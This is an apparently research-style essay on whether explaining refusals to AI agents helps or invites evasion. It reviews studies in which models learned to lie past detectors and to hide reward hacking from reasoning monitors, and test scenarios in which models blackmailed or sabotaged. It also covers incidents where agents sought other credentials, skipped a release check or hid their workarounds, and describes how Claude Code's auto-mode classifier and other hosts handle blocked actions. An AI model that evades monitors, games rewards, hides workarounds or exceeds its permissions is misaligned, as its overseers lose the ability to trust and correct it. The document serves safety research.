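Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models using a lie detector. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2. Missed lies scored highest because Cundy and Gleave assumed that ordinary raters prefer a pleasing lie if they don't know it is a lie.

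Suppose a truthful answer scores 1, a caught lie scores -1 and a missed lie scores 2. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the group contains one truthful answer and one caught lie, the average is 0, so training encourages the truth and discourages the lie. If the group also contains a missed lie, the average rises to 2/3. The truthful answer is then above average by 1/3 and the missed lie by 4/3, so training reinforces the missed lie four times as strongly. The same penalty therefore teaches honesty only until the model happens to produce a lie that the monitor misses.

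An agent trained on the customer list task could face similar rewards. It might earn 1 point for leaving the list where it is and telling the user why, lose 1 point for a move the monitor refuses, and earn 2 points for a copy the monitor misses, because the task then looks finished.

If the detector caught every lie with the same probability *p*, a lie would earn 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* points on average. That is more than the 1 point the truth earns only if *p* is below 1/3, so a detector that caught half of all lies would be enough to make lying score worse than telling the truth. In practice the detector has to catch a much larger share, because it catches some kinds of lie less often than others and the model can learn to tell the kinds it often misses.

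Cundy and Gleave tested whether training on a monitor's verdicts teaches concealment, using about 65,000 pairs of answers, one true and one false. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened at an app company, and the company's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to minors. The detector used the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify lies. When the model practiced by generating its own answers, it lied in 8% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% after training with one that caught 57%. The lying rate rose abruptly when the catch rate fell below roughly 70%. Below that level, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies.

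Two other training choices also affected how often models lied. Models that learned only from the prepared pairs, without generating answers of their own, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, probably because they had little opportunity to learn which lies the detector would miss. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from the original, honest model brought lying close to zero, while a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers.

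Many of the evasive models' lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have produced more false positives. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for this kind of adaptation.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues used such a monitor to look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the known tests but doesn't work in general. The monitor caught far more hacking than one given only the model's actions, according to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris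 and Roger, 2026). But the model learned to hide its intent when Baker and colleagues trained it against the monitor.

Google later saw a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

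If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in wording therefore greatly overstates the decline in open hacking, and would have led anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning to think the penalty was working.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. In the second run, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% increase in hacking, since models often hack more as training continues because hacking earns reward.

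Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested the effect of a monitor under controlled conditions. They trained small Qwen models on three kinds of task, each of which could be hacked:

- programming problems, where the model could write code that passed only the two tests it had seen
- hard math problems, where the grader accepted any negative number as correct
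- translating theorems into the formal language Lean, where the grader checked only the syntax, so a meaningless statement could pass

Some models received a reward only for passing the grader. Others received an additional reward when a monitor read their reasoning and found no sign of hacking. On the programming problems, hacking declined at first, for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps. Then the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went back to hacking. On the other two tasks, hacking increased more slowly with the monitor than without it, but the monitor became less and less able to detect it.

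On the math and Lean tasks, though, the reasoning also became misleading when training used no monitor. The models wrote plausible steps and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. A penalty on reasoning can make concealment worse, but reasoning can also become misleading without one.

Anwar and colleagues largely prevented the problem with a further reward for reasoning that predicts the model's output. For a task *x*, they compared how likely the output *o* was given its own reasoning *z* with how likely it was, on average, given the reasoning *z*ₖ from each of 16 attempts at the same task:

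*I* = log *π*(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [(1/16) Σ *π*(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*)]

Here *π* is the probability the model assigns to the output. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average, the ratio is four, which is two bits. Honest-looking reasoning followed by a hack earns little, because the reasoning doesn't make the hack more likely. With this reward, the models unlearned hacking on the programming problems and never started hacking on the math problems, even though the monitor's verdict still counted toward the reward. On the Lean task, they hacked less but didn't stop.

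The researchers had encouraged hacking by training on a few examples of it for the programming problems and giving hints for the math problems. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens once a model has found a hack than of how often models find one.

All these monitors judged text or internal activity. A monitor that sees only tool calls gives an agent no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning. But training that penalizes the agent for each refused call can still favor harmful calls that the monitor misses.

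### Training on the reasons for rules

Other studies tested whether explanations make training more effective. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional test scenarios. They trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy still misbehaved.

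| Training examples | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional examples | 22% |
| Similar situations, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last set was about 28 times smaller than the one above it, and its examples looked very different from the tests because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model therefore probably hadn't just memorized what to do in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehavior rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

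The examples may have differed in more than their reasons. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions to improve its reasoning while it wrote the examples, and these could also have changed its tone and choice of actions. The training also used explanations from the answers that users see, not private reasoning.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

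Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that the reasons given for a preference can affect what a model learns from the same examples. They first trained one model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses by the value of affordable food, and another on documents that explained it by American patriotism. They then trained both models to prefer those cheeses. Afterward, the first model favored affordable items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

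Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. If an agent in training is repeatedly refused when it tries to move customer lists into the vendor's folder, it might learn that vendors shouldn't receive customer data, or only that the move command fails there. Explaining the refusals could help it learn the broader lesson, although Li and colleagues didn't test refusals.

They also compared three rulebooks with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added detailed subrules, and one explained the values behind the rules. The last two were equally long, and each model received the same amount of training data. They then tested the models as agents that could harm someone to avoid being replaced, and measured how often each model twisted its own safety rules to justify doing so. For one Qwen model, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For a newer one,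 it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

### When the reward contradicts the reasons

Khursheed and colleagues examined what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking the rules, which nothing in those tests did. They taught the open model gpt-oss-20b five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. In one experiment, they then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that style, compared with 60% for the models that had learned the rules. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

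The rules did affect how the models reasoned. The models that had learned the rules argued in 92% of their harmful answers that the rules didn't apply, for example because an item was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. In a second experiment, with coding tasks that rewarded hacking, both the original model and the rule-trained models learned to hack, but monitors caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' hacks.

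The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One version gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the model's constitution contained them, and a third derived the other rules from a preference for American interests. The third version said that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason is rather contrived, and a more convincing one might work better.

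The results don't contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, who tested situations that training hadn't covered. They wrote that they didn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack when training encourages it. Reasons seem to help a model apply a rule where it has received no other guidance, but they help much less when training repeatedly rewards breaking the rule.

### What a direct test would compare

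A penalty on reasoning and an explained refusal affect training differently. The penalty lowers the score of what the model wrote, which gives the model an incentive to write something else. The explanation is text that the model reads, and training normally favors or discourages only the model's own output. The explanation therefore affects training indirectly, by changing what the model tries next. It might lead to more safe recoveries, more workarounds or both, and the reward determines which of them training reinforces.

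In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues used their reward for predictive reasoning to train the larger model GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, and told some copies how the grading worked. A model might game this reward by repeating the answer in its reasoning. When told nothing about the grading, the model repeated its answer at least twice in 3.8% of attempts. This rose to 55.1% with a short description of the grading, and to 26.0% with a detailed one that also explained how to exploit the reward. With the detailed description but no reward for predictive reasoning, the figure was 2.0%. The information had a large effect only when the model was also rewarded for predictive reasoning. But a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts with either description, and the experiment involved no refused actions.

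Researchers could test refusals directly by training four copies of one agent on the same tasks with the same imperfect monitor. Two copies would receive refusals alone, and two would also receive the reasons. Within each pair, refusals would lower the reward for one copy and leave it unchanged for the other. This would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the penalty. Each condition would need several training runs, because whether a model finds a gap in the monitor can depend on chance.

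Afterward, all the agents would face new tasks and a different monitor, which would sometimes explain its refusals. The researchers would count workarounds, unreported workarounds and safe recoveries. They would need their own record of what happened, since the monitor would record a successful evasion as compliance. If agents trained with explanations used more workarounds even when the new monitor didn't explain its refusals, the explanations would have taught a lasting habit of evasion. If the increase appeared only among agents that had lost reward for refusals, whether or not they had received explanations, the penalty would be the more likely cause.

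## What deployed agents are told, and reported failures

Companies that sell agents have had to decide what to put in a refusal without such a test. The coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all receive a reason after a refusal. They differ in who writes the reason and what advice comes with it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. At the time, Claude Code normally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

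The classifier, which in March was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks all actions except those that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the user's project, which the user can review later. It applies more than 20 default rules, which cover actions such as sending internal data outside the company, turning off logs and releasing software without review. Users can add their own rules and exceptions, and list the servers and websites they trust.

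When the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the host returns the reason as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith, look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. This gives the agent a general recovery hint but doesn't name another tool. In Lian and colleagues' experiment, an instruction not to work around refusals helped a great deal with one model and very little with another. Anthropic's account of auto mode includes no test of the message's wording.

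After three consecutive refusals, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the host ends the session. At the published false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before it received 20 mistaken refusals, and three in a row would almost never occur by chance.

But these mistakes aren't independent. If nobody has told the classifier that a storage server belongs to the company, it may refuse every attempt to write there. Anthropic advises in its guide to configuring auto mode that repeated refusals for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. The limits can therefore stop an honest agent that keeps getting the same mistaken refusal, as well as one that is determined to get past the classifier.

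Auto mode counts refusals, but Anthropic doesn't describe a memory of forbidden results like the one Lian and colleagues tested. The classifier has to recognize each new attempt. Its instructions help by requiring it to judge what an action would do, however the agent words the command.

### Why the monitor doesn't read the agent's arguments

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's other text and the results of its calls. To get an action approved, an agent might write that the user has already agreed, or that the files it is about to delete are its own. Anthropic wanted to keep such claims from influencing the classifier.

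This design limits what an agent can do with the reason for a refusal. Suppose the classifier blocks the agent from sharing the customer list because the user never asked for that. The agent can't argue against the refusal, because the classifier doesn't read its reply. The agent can still change the action, give up or ask the user.

The classifier does not receive the results of tool calls, which protects it from instructions planted in them. A web page can still mislead the agent, so a separate program scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

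Anthropic tried two alternative classifiers. One that also read the agent's messages and tool results did worse on a test set of overeager actions. One that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's narrow view doesn't show where the agent got its information. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The host now supplies some facts, such as whether a code repository is public, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about them.

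The classifier relies mainly on the user's messages to judge consent, and it often misreads them. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

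Explaining a refusal could reduce this weakness or make it worse. An agent that learns it lacks consent may ask the user a precise question and get a precise answer. But it may also ask a vague question, and the classifier may then treat the user's "yes" as permission for more than the user meant.

### What the error rates measure

Anthropic measured the 0.4% false positive rate on its own employees' work, which may differ from work at other companies. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed, so a rough 95% interval for the true rate is 9% to 30%.

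Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the classifier missed 5.7%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic used some of its results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

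All these figures describe verdicts on proposed actions. They leave out what the agent did after a refusal, including how often it recovered safely and how often it reached the forbidden result on a later attempt. A second attempt may be easier to catch because it resembles the first, or harder because the agent used the reason for the refusal to choose it. The published miss rates can't show which is true.

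Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off the checks altogether, but not as a substitute for careful human review of important systems.

### The reported change in September

According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, auto mode stopped retrying actions "the safety check declined" on September 22, 2026, and now refuses them once and explains why. Claude Code's official changelog doesn't list this among that day's additions and changes (Anthropic, 2026), though it may have been one of the smaller fixes and improvements.

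Even if the account is correct, it probably concerns failures of the monitor rather than ordinary refusals. The classifier sometimes reaches no verdict, because a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request or because the classifier's answer is unreadable. Claude Code then blocks the agent's action, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. On this reading, the host used to resubmit the same action to the classifier and has stopped doing so. On October 22, a month after the reported change, Anthropic still described auto mode as blocking risky actions while Claude looks for another route.

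An ordinary refusal therefore seems to work much as it did in March. The agent learns the reason and continues. Anthropic's August description gives the same limits of three and 20 refusals.

According to the configuration guide, the user can see the name of the rule that the classifier applied, such as "Production Deploy", beneath a refused call. If the agent learns only this name, it gains only a few bits of information, by the count given earlier. The rules aren't secret, since Anthropic lets any user print the default ones in full, but it's uncertain how the classifier will apply a rule to a particular action.

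Users can also lift a refusal. If they mark the refused action for retry, Claude Code tells the agent that it may repeat the call. For most rules, a user message that specifically describes the action is enough to overrule the classifier. The strictest rules, which by default cover sending data to outsiders, can't be overruled this way, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

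Claude Code also shows the user whether an action was refused or the monitor failed. If the classifier reaches no verdict, the user sees a notice that the check had no usable answer, and the action doesn't appear in the list of recent refusals.

### Other changes to the messages

The changelog records several changes to what agents learn about their limits. In August, Anthropic removed the list of permitted network addresses from the instructions for commands that run in a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer. Giving the agent the list had made it too cautious, because it would assume that every other address was off limits. Now it tries to reach the new address, and the user can approve it.

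In September, Anthropic switched customers who use Claude through certain cloud providers to the sandbox description that other customers already had. It presents the sandbox as the boundary of the task, which gives the agent a reason to stay inside, whereas a bare list of restrictions might look like obstacles. The changelog gives no figures on whether the wording made a difference.

Another September change adds a recovery hint to a refusal. Claude Code asks the user before the agent runs certain dangerous deletion commands. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code now refuses the command and suggests rewriting it, so that unattended sessions can continue. This is good advice if the command might delete more than the user intended, because the agent can write a narrower one. If the user wouldn't want the deletion at all, the same hint could lead the agent to work around the refusal.

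An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent, and Anthropic's safeguards sometimes stop the subagent. The main agent could then do the work itself, which might produce the result the safeguards had blocked. A change in November made this workaround less likely. The main agent is now advised to retry with a narrower request or tell the user instead.

### Refusals in OpenAI's and Google's tools

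Different people control the wording of a refusal in each of the three hosts whose source code Lian and colleagues read. The table also includes Claude Code's auto mode and the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, whose instructions came up earlier.

| Host | Who writes the reason | What else the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The developer of the application | No separate sign of a refusal |
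| Codex, with a user's own check | The author of the check | No separate sign of a refusal |
| Codex, with automatic review | The reviewing model | An instruction not to use a workaround |
| Gemini CLI | The author of the policy | A fixed opening sentence stating that policy denied the call |
| Claude Code auto mode | The classifier | An instruction to find a safer path and not route around the block |

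From Gemini CLI's opening sentence, the agent always learns that a policy was involved, even if the policy's author adds nothing. With the Agents SDK, the developer decides whether to mention a policy and may write only that the call failed. Lian and colleagues' agents treated such unexplained failures much like faults.

Tools that connect through the MCP standard can mark a result as an error, but the Agents SDK gives the agent only the text, so the agent has to rely on the wording even to learn that the call failed.

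Hosts that let users write the reason for a refusal also let them write the recovery hint, so a sensible default from OpenAI or Google doesn't protect an agent whose administrator has added bad advice.

### Advice in public policy files

Lian and colleagues collected public Gemini CLI policy files in November 2026 to see what administrators write. They excluded copies of Google-supplied policies and counted only rules with a message for the agent, which left 403 distinct refusal messages from 108 repositories. At least 91 included advice on what to do next, and at least 62 of those gave another way to continue, such as a different tool or command.

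Such advice was more common in a smaller sample of rules written for Claude Code with the hookify add-on. Of 84 blocking rules, 67 told the agent what to do next and 53 suggested an alternative.

Most of the advice in the 62 messages was harmless. For example, some rules direct the agent to edit a template instead of a file that contains secrets. This advice helps the agent comply, because following it keeps the secrets safe and may still let the agent finish its task.

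A few messages do seem to undermine the rule they accompany. One policy blocks a command that deletes files and advises the agent to use a file manager instead. Another blocks two download programs to stop outgoing traffic, then suggests a different way to fetch data in test code. The advice may still be what the author wants. An author worried about accidental mass deletion may not mind an agent deleting one file with a safer tool, but if the author wants no deletions at all, the advice defeats the purpose of the rule.

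Whether such advice could lead an agent to a forbidden result also depends on the other rules in force. In the Gemini CLI sample, 437 of the 468 rules that block shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) match a command's opening words or some other text pattern. Such rules often miss the same action written another way. One policy author reported that an earlier list of blocked commands let through 94 of 145 attempts in the author's own test. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code approval rules that match only the beginning of a command, and recommends checking the full command if the boundary must be firm.

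Tools can add their own recovery hints. Lian and colleagues examined the error messages of the 99 most downloaded MCP servers on npm, a collection of software packages. At least 26 gave recovery hints, and 12 suggested another route. In three servers, the message suggesting another route was a refusal or an access error. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers couldn't see messages that servers generate while running.

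The survey covers what people wrote, so it can't show how often agents received or followed these messages. Public files may also differ from companies' private policies.

### What agents knew in reported incidents

Anthropic has described about ten cases in which its agents did, or tried to do, something harmful inside the company. In three of them, the agent had first run into a failure.

In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do, according to Anthropic. As far as the account shows, the upload failed because of a fault, so it was reasonable for the agent to look for another way. But this one would have made the report public, which the original upload wouldn't have done. Only a check of the new action could catch the problem, because the host hadn't yet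 refused anything that a memory of refused results could include.

In another case, a software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic lists this as the kind of action that auto mode should block. It is the closest of these cases to a workaround after a refusal, since the check served as a simple monitor. The agent presumably knew that the check had failed, but the published account leaves out whether the failure message gave a cause or mentioned the option to skip the check, so the agent may have used information from the message or already known about the option.

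In the third case, mentioned earlier, an agent searched for other credentials after an authentication error. Such an error can mean that a login has expired or that someone has deliberately restricted access. Without the exact message, we can't tell whether the agent ignored a restriction or mistook it for a fault.

The accounts of the other cases include no earlier failure or refusal that the agent could have learned from. One user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The user had already stated the limit in the request, so a better explanation of the rules might not have helped. In a long session, another agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked both actions before they took effect.

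Some of the remaining cases arose from vague requests. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete shared copies that the user may have wanted to keep. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A refusal that explained the uncertainty could help, because the agent could then ask the user what they meant.

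In the three cases from August, the agent either found a safer path or consulted the user after the refusal. But Anthropic chose these cases as examples of harm that auto mode had prevented, so they couldn't have included one in which an agent got past the monitor.

A company might not notice such a case. Lian and colleagues point out that the host's log of a workaround shows only a refusal followed by a permitted call. A safe recovery can leave the same record.

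### Comparisons that don't vary the message

The larger studies of auto mode have comparison groups, but the groups differ in who checks the actions. In the most careful one, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). This is strong evidence that auto mode's classifier notices danger more reliably than people clicking through requests. But the study ended with the decision to approve or refuse, so no agent had to respond to a refusal.

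Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for risky changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice will have more opportunities for serious harm in their manual sessions. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

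At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. We can't tell how much harm auto mode prevented at Gusto without knowing how long the sessions were or which refusals were correct.

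Comparisons between products mix even more causes. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. Without a monitor, 0.09% succeeded against Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference between the products seems to come from the models. OpenAI's monitor clearly helped, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from blocking attacks and how much from the explanations the agent received. OpenAI has since released a new version of the monitor.

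A company could isolate the effect of explanations by randomly giving some sessions the full reason for a refusal and others no reason, while keeping the model, the classifier and the limits the same. It would then have to check what happened to the files, accounts and data that each refusal was meant to protect.

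## What explanations do for the people in charge

Even if such a test showed that agents do just as well without reasons, the host would still have to give the reasons to someone. In the customer list example, up to four people might need to know why the file didn't move.

| Person | What they have to decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to approve the action, change the request or do without it | What the agent tried to do and why it stopped |
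| Developer | Whether the refusal was a mistake, and how to correct it | The exact call and the rule it ran into |
| Administrator | Whether the rule itself needs changing | Which rules cause refusals, how often and for whom |
| Auditor | Whether the refusal was right and the agent respected it | Who made the request, which rules applied and what happened next |

The user can't rely on the agent to report refusals, since GPT-4o mini didn't mention the ones it had worked around. It is safer for the host to show refusals to the user directly.

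A workaround and a safe recovery can look the same in a log. If the log also records the reason for a refusal, such as keeping customer data from a vendor, an auditor can check whether any later call gave the vendor that data.

### Correcting a false positive

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to upload a list of invented customers to the vendor's cloud storage, and auto mode refuses. Anthropic's configuration guide describes what the developer can do next.

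The developer sees the label "Data Exfiltration" below the refused call, the name of a rule against sending data to outsiders. They open the list of recent refusals to see the exact command, then print the rule's full wording. The classifier treats any destination missing from its configuration as a possible leak, and nobody has added the vendor's storage to that configuration.

The rule's name also shows that neither a new message from the user nor a written exception can override it, because it is one of the strict rules. The remaining option is to correct the classifier's description of the company, a set of plain-language entries about trusted destinations and sensitive data.

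The quickest fix is to list the vendor's storage as trusted, but that might let the real customer list through too. A careful developer would also add an entry stating where the company keeps its real customer records and who may receive them. Anthropic recommends such entries so that the classifier doesn't have to guess from a file's contents.

The developer then prints the configuration to confirm that the new entries are in effect, and asks the agent to upload the list again. The second attempt is necessary because the classifier is a language model, and the rule it cited may not fully explain its decision. It would also be sensible to check that the classifier still blocks the agent from sending the vendor a harmless file from the protected location.

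The new entries belong in the developer's own settings or the company's central ones. The classifier ignores entries in a project's files, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions. A developer's personal exception can override all but the strictest company rules, so two employees may get different verdicts on the same action. An auditor therefore needs a record of both the reason for the verdict and the configuration at the time.

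Without a recorded reason, the developer knows only that the upload failed. The cause could be an expired login, a network problem, the vendor's permissions or the monitor. The developer might renew the login, get broader access to the storage and finally turn off auto mode. If the upload then works, the developer knows that the monitor blocked it but not which rule applied, and may leave auto mode off. The broader access may also stay in place, although it didn't fix the problem.

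Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators deal with denied access. They found that many security misconfigurations came from trial and error, and they consider inadequate feedback a fundamental reason for it. If a company hides why it denied access in order to protect its rules, its staff may therefore weaken those rules by accident.

### Explanations on Reddit

Most of the field evidence on how people respond to explained refusals comes from Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of communities, each with its own rules. Volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts that break the rules and sometimes explain why.

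*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million posts. It sorted explanations for removals by topic and used regression models to relate them to users' later behavior. Explanations were associated with lower odds of later removals, and those from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

The effect seems to be modest. In a MetaFilter discussion of the paper, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a moderator estimated that explaining every removal would reduce later removals by about 20%. About a fifth of Reddit posts are removed, so this would lower the share to 16% or 17%, depending on whether the 20% refers to the share or the odds. The moderator added that writing the explanations would take more work than it saved. This matters less for an automated monitor, which can explain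 a refusal with almost no extra work.

The same moderator said they explained only some removals, partly to avoid arguments with hostile users. If moderators mostly write to people who seem receptive, those people might have improved without an explanation. A regression can correct for this only to the extent that the data include what the moderators noticed.

*Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) used a stronger design to study post removals in 40 communities, comparing how users' behavior changed after a removal with how other users' behavior changed over the same period. The data covered about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts, according to a University of Florida summary (Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*). After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts received more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when users received an explanation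 or guidelines. But moderators presumably still chose who received an explanation, so the evidence is better for removals than for explanations.

People who see an explanation given to someone else may respond to it too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, examined 85.5 million posts in two large communities and found that users who saw explanations of other people's removals later posted more than similar users who hadn't. Posting more doesn't necessarily mean complying better with the rules.

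### When longer explanations went with more violations

For *Who, Why, and How* (2026), Zhou, Young and colleagues collected 11.8 million moderation messages sent to 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. Every case included a message, so the study compares kinds of message and can't show what happens when users receive none.

They estimated the probability of three outcomes for each user. "Resistance" meant that moderators acted against an unusually large share of the user's later posts. "Self-censorship" meant a sharp drop in posting, and "compliance" meant that neither occurred.

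Resistance was higher when messages were longer and more elaborate. This association was almost five times as strong after harmful or illegal content as after account problems, such as having too low a reputation score to post. But resistance was lower overall when messages explained causes. When messages linked their points logically, resistance was lower after formatting violations, which users can easily correct, and higher after account problems, which they often can't.

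These results call for some caution. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and context that Zhou and colleagues tested remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Moderators may also write longer messages to people who have behaved worse, and those people might have caused more trouble whatever message they received.

Compliance was highest after messages from bots. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.078 higher than after messages from shared moderator accounts and 0.045 higher than after messages from individual moderators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated refusal less personally.

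However, the measure of compliance has a serious gap, because someone who learns to break the rules without moderators noticing looks just like someone who has stopped breaking them. Zhou and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation are following the rules or getting around them. The 2019 study has the same problem because it also counted removals.

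### Why agents may respond differently

People's reactions to a refusal depend partly on whether they think it is fair. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 Reddit users, taken a few hours after their posts were removed. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. An agent may have learned similar reactions from human writing, but it has no standing in a community to protect, and we can't assume that a sense of fairness restrains it.

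Reddit users can apply what they learn to posts they write weeks later, whereas an agent usually loses the explanation when its session ends. Within the session, though, the agent can act on it much faster than a person could. A frustrated user may leave the site, but an agent still has a task to finish and may try several other tools within a minute.

An average is also less useful when a single violation can do serious harm. A community benefits if explanations reduce violations by a fifth, even if a few people use them to evade the moderators. But a company whose customer list leaks once gains little from better behavior in all the other sessions.

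These studies apply more directly to the people who use agents. In the survey, 37% of participants didn't understand why moderators had removed their post, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who are just as confused about why a monitor refuses their agent's requests might turn off the monitor or approve whatever the agent asks for. None of the Reddit studies tested whether this happens, but either response would weaken the monitor more than most workarounds by the agent would.

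### How much to disclose after denying access

Researchers in access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may use what, have worked on this problem for more than 20 years. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) covers systems whose permissions can depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. A person can't easily guess why such a system has denied access, but a full explanation might reveal a confidential policy.

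The Know system searches for changes that would lead to access and suggests the most relevant ones. A second set of rules, called a meta-policy, limits which parts of the policy it may disclose. Know therefore separates whether to allow an action from how much to tell whoever requested it, two decisions that agent hosts often combine.

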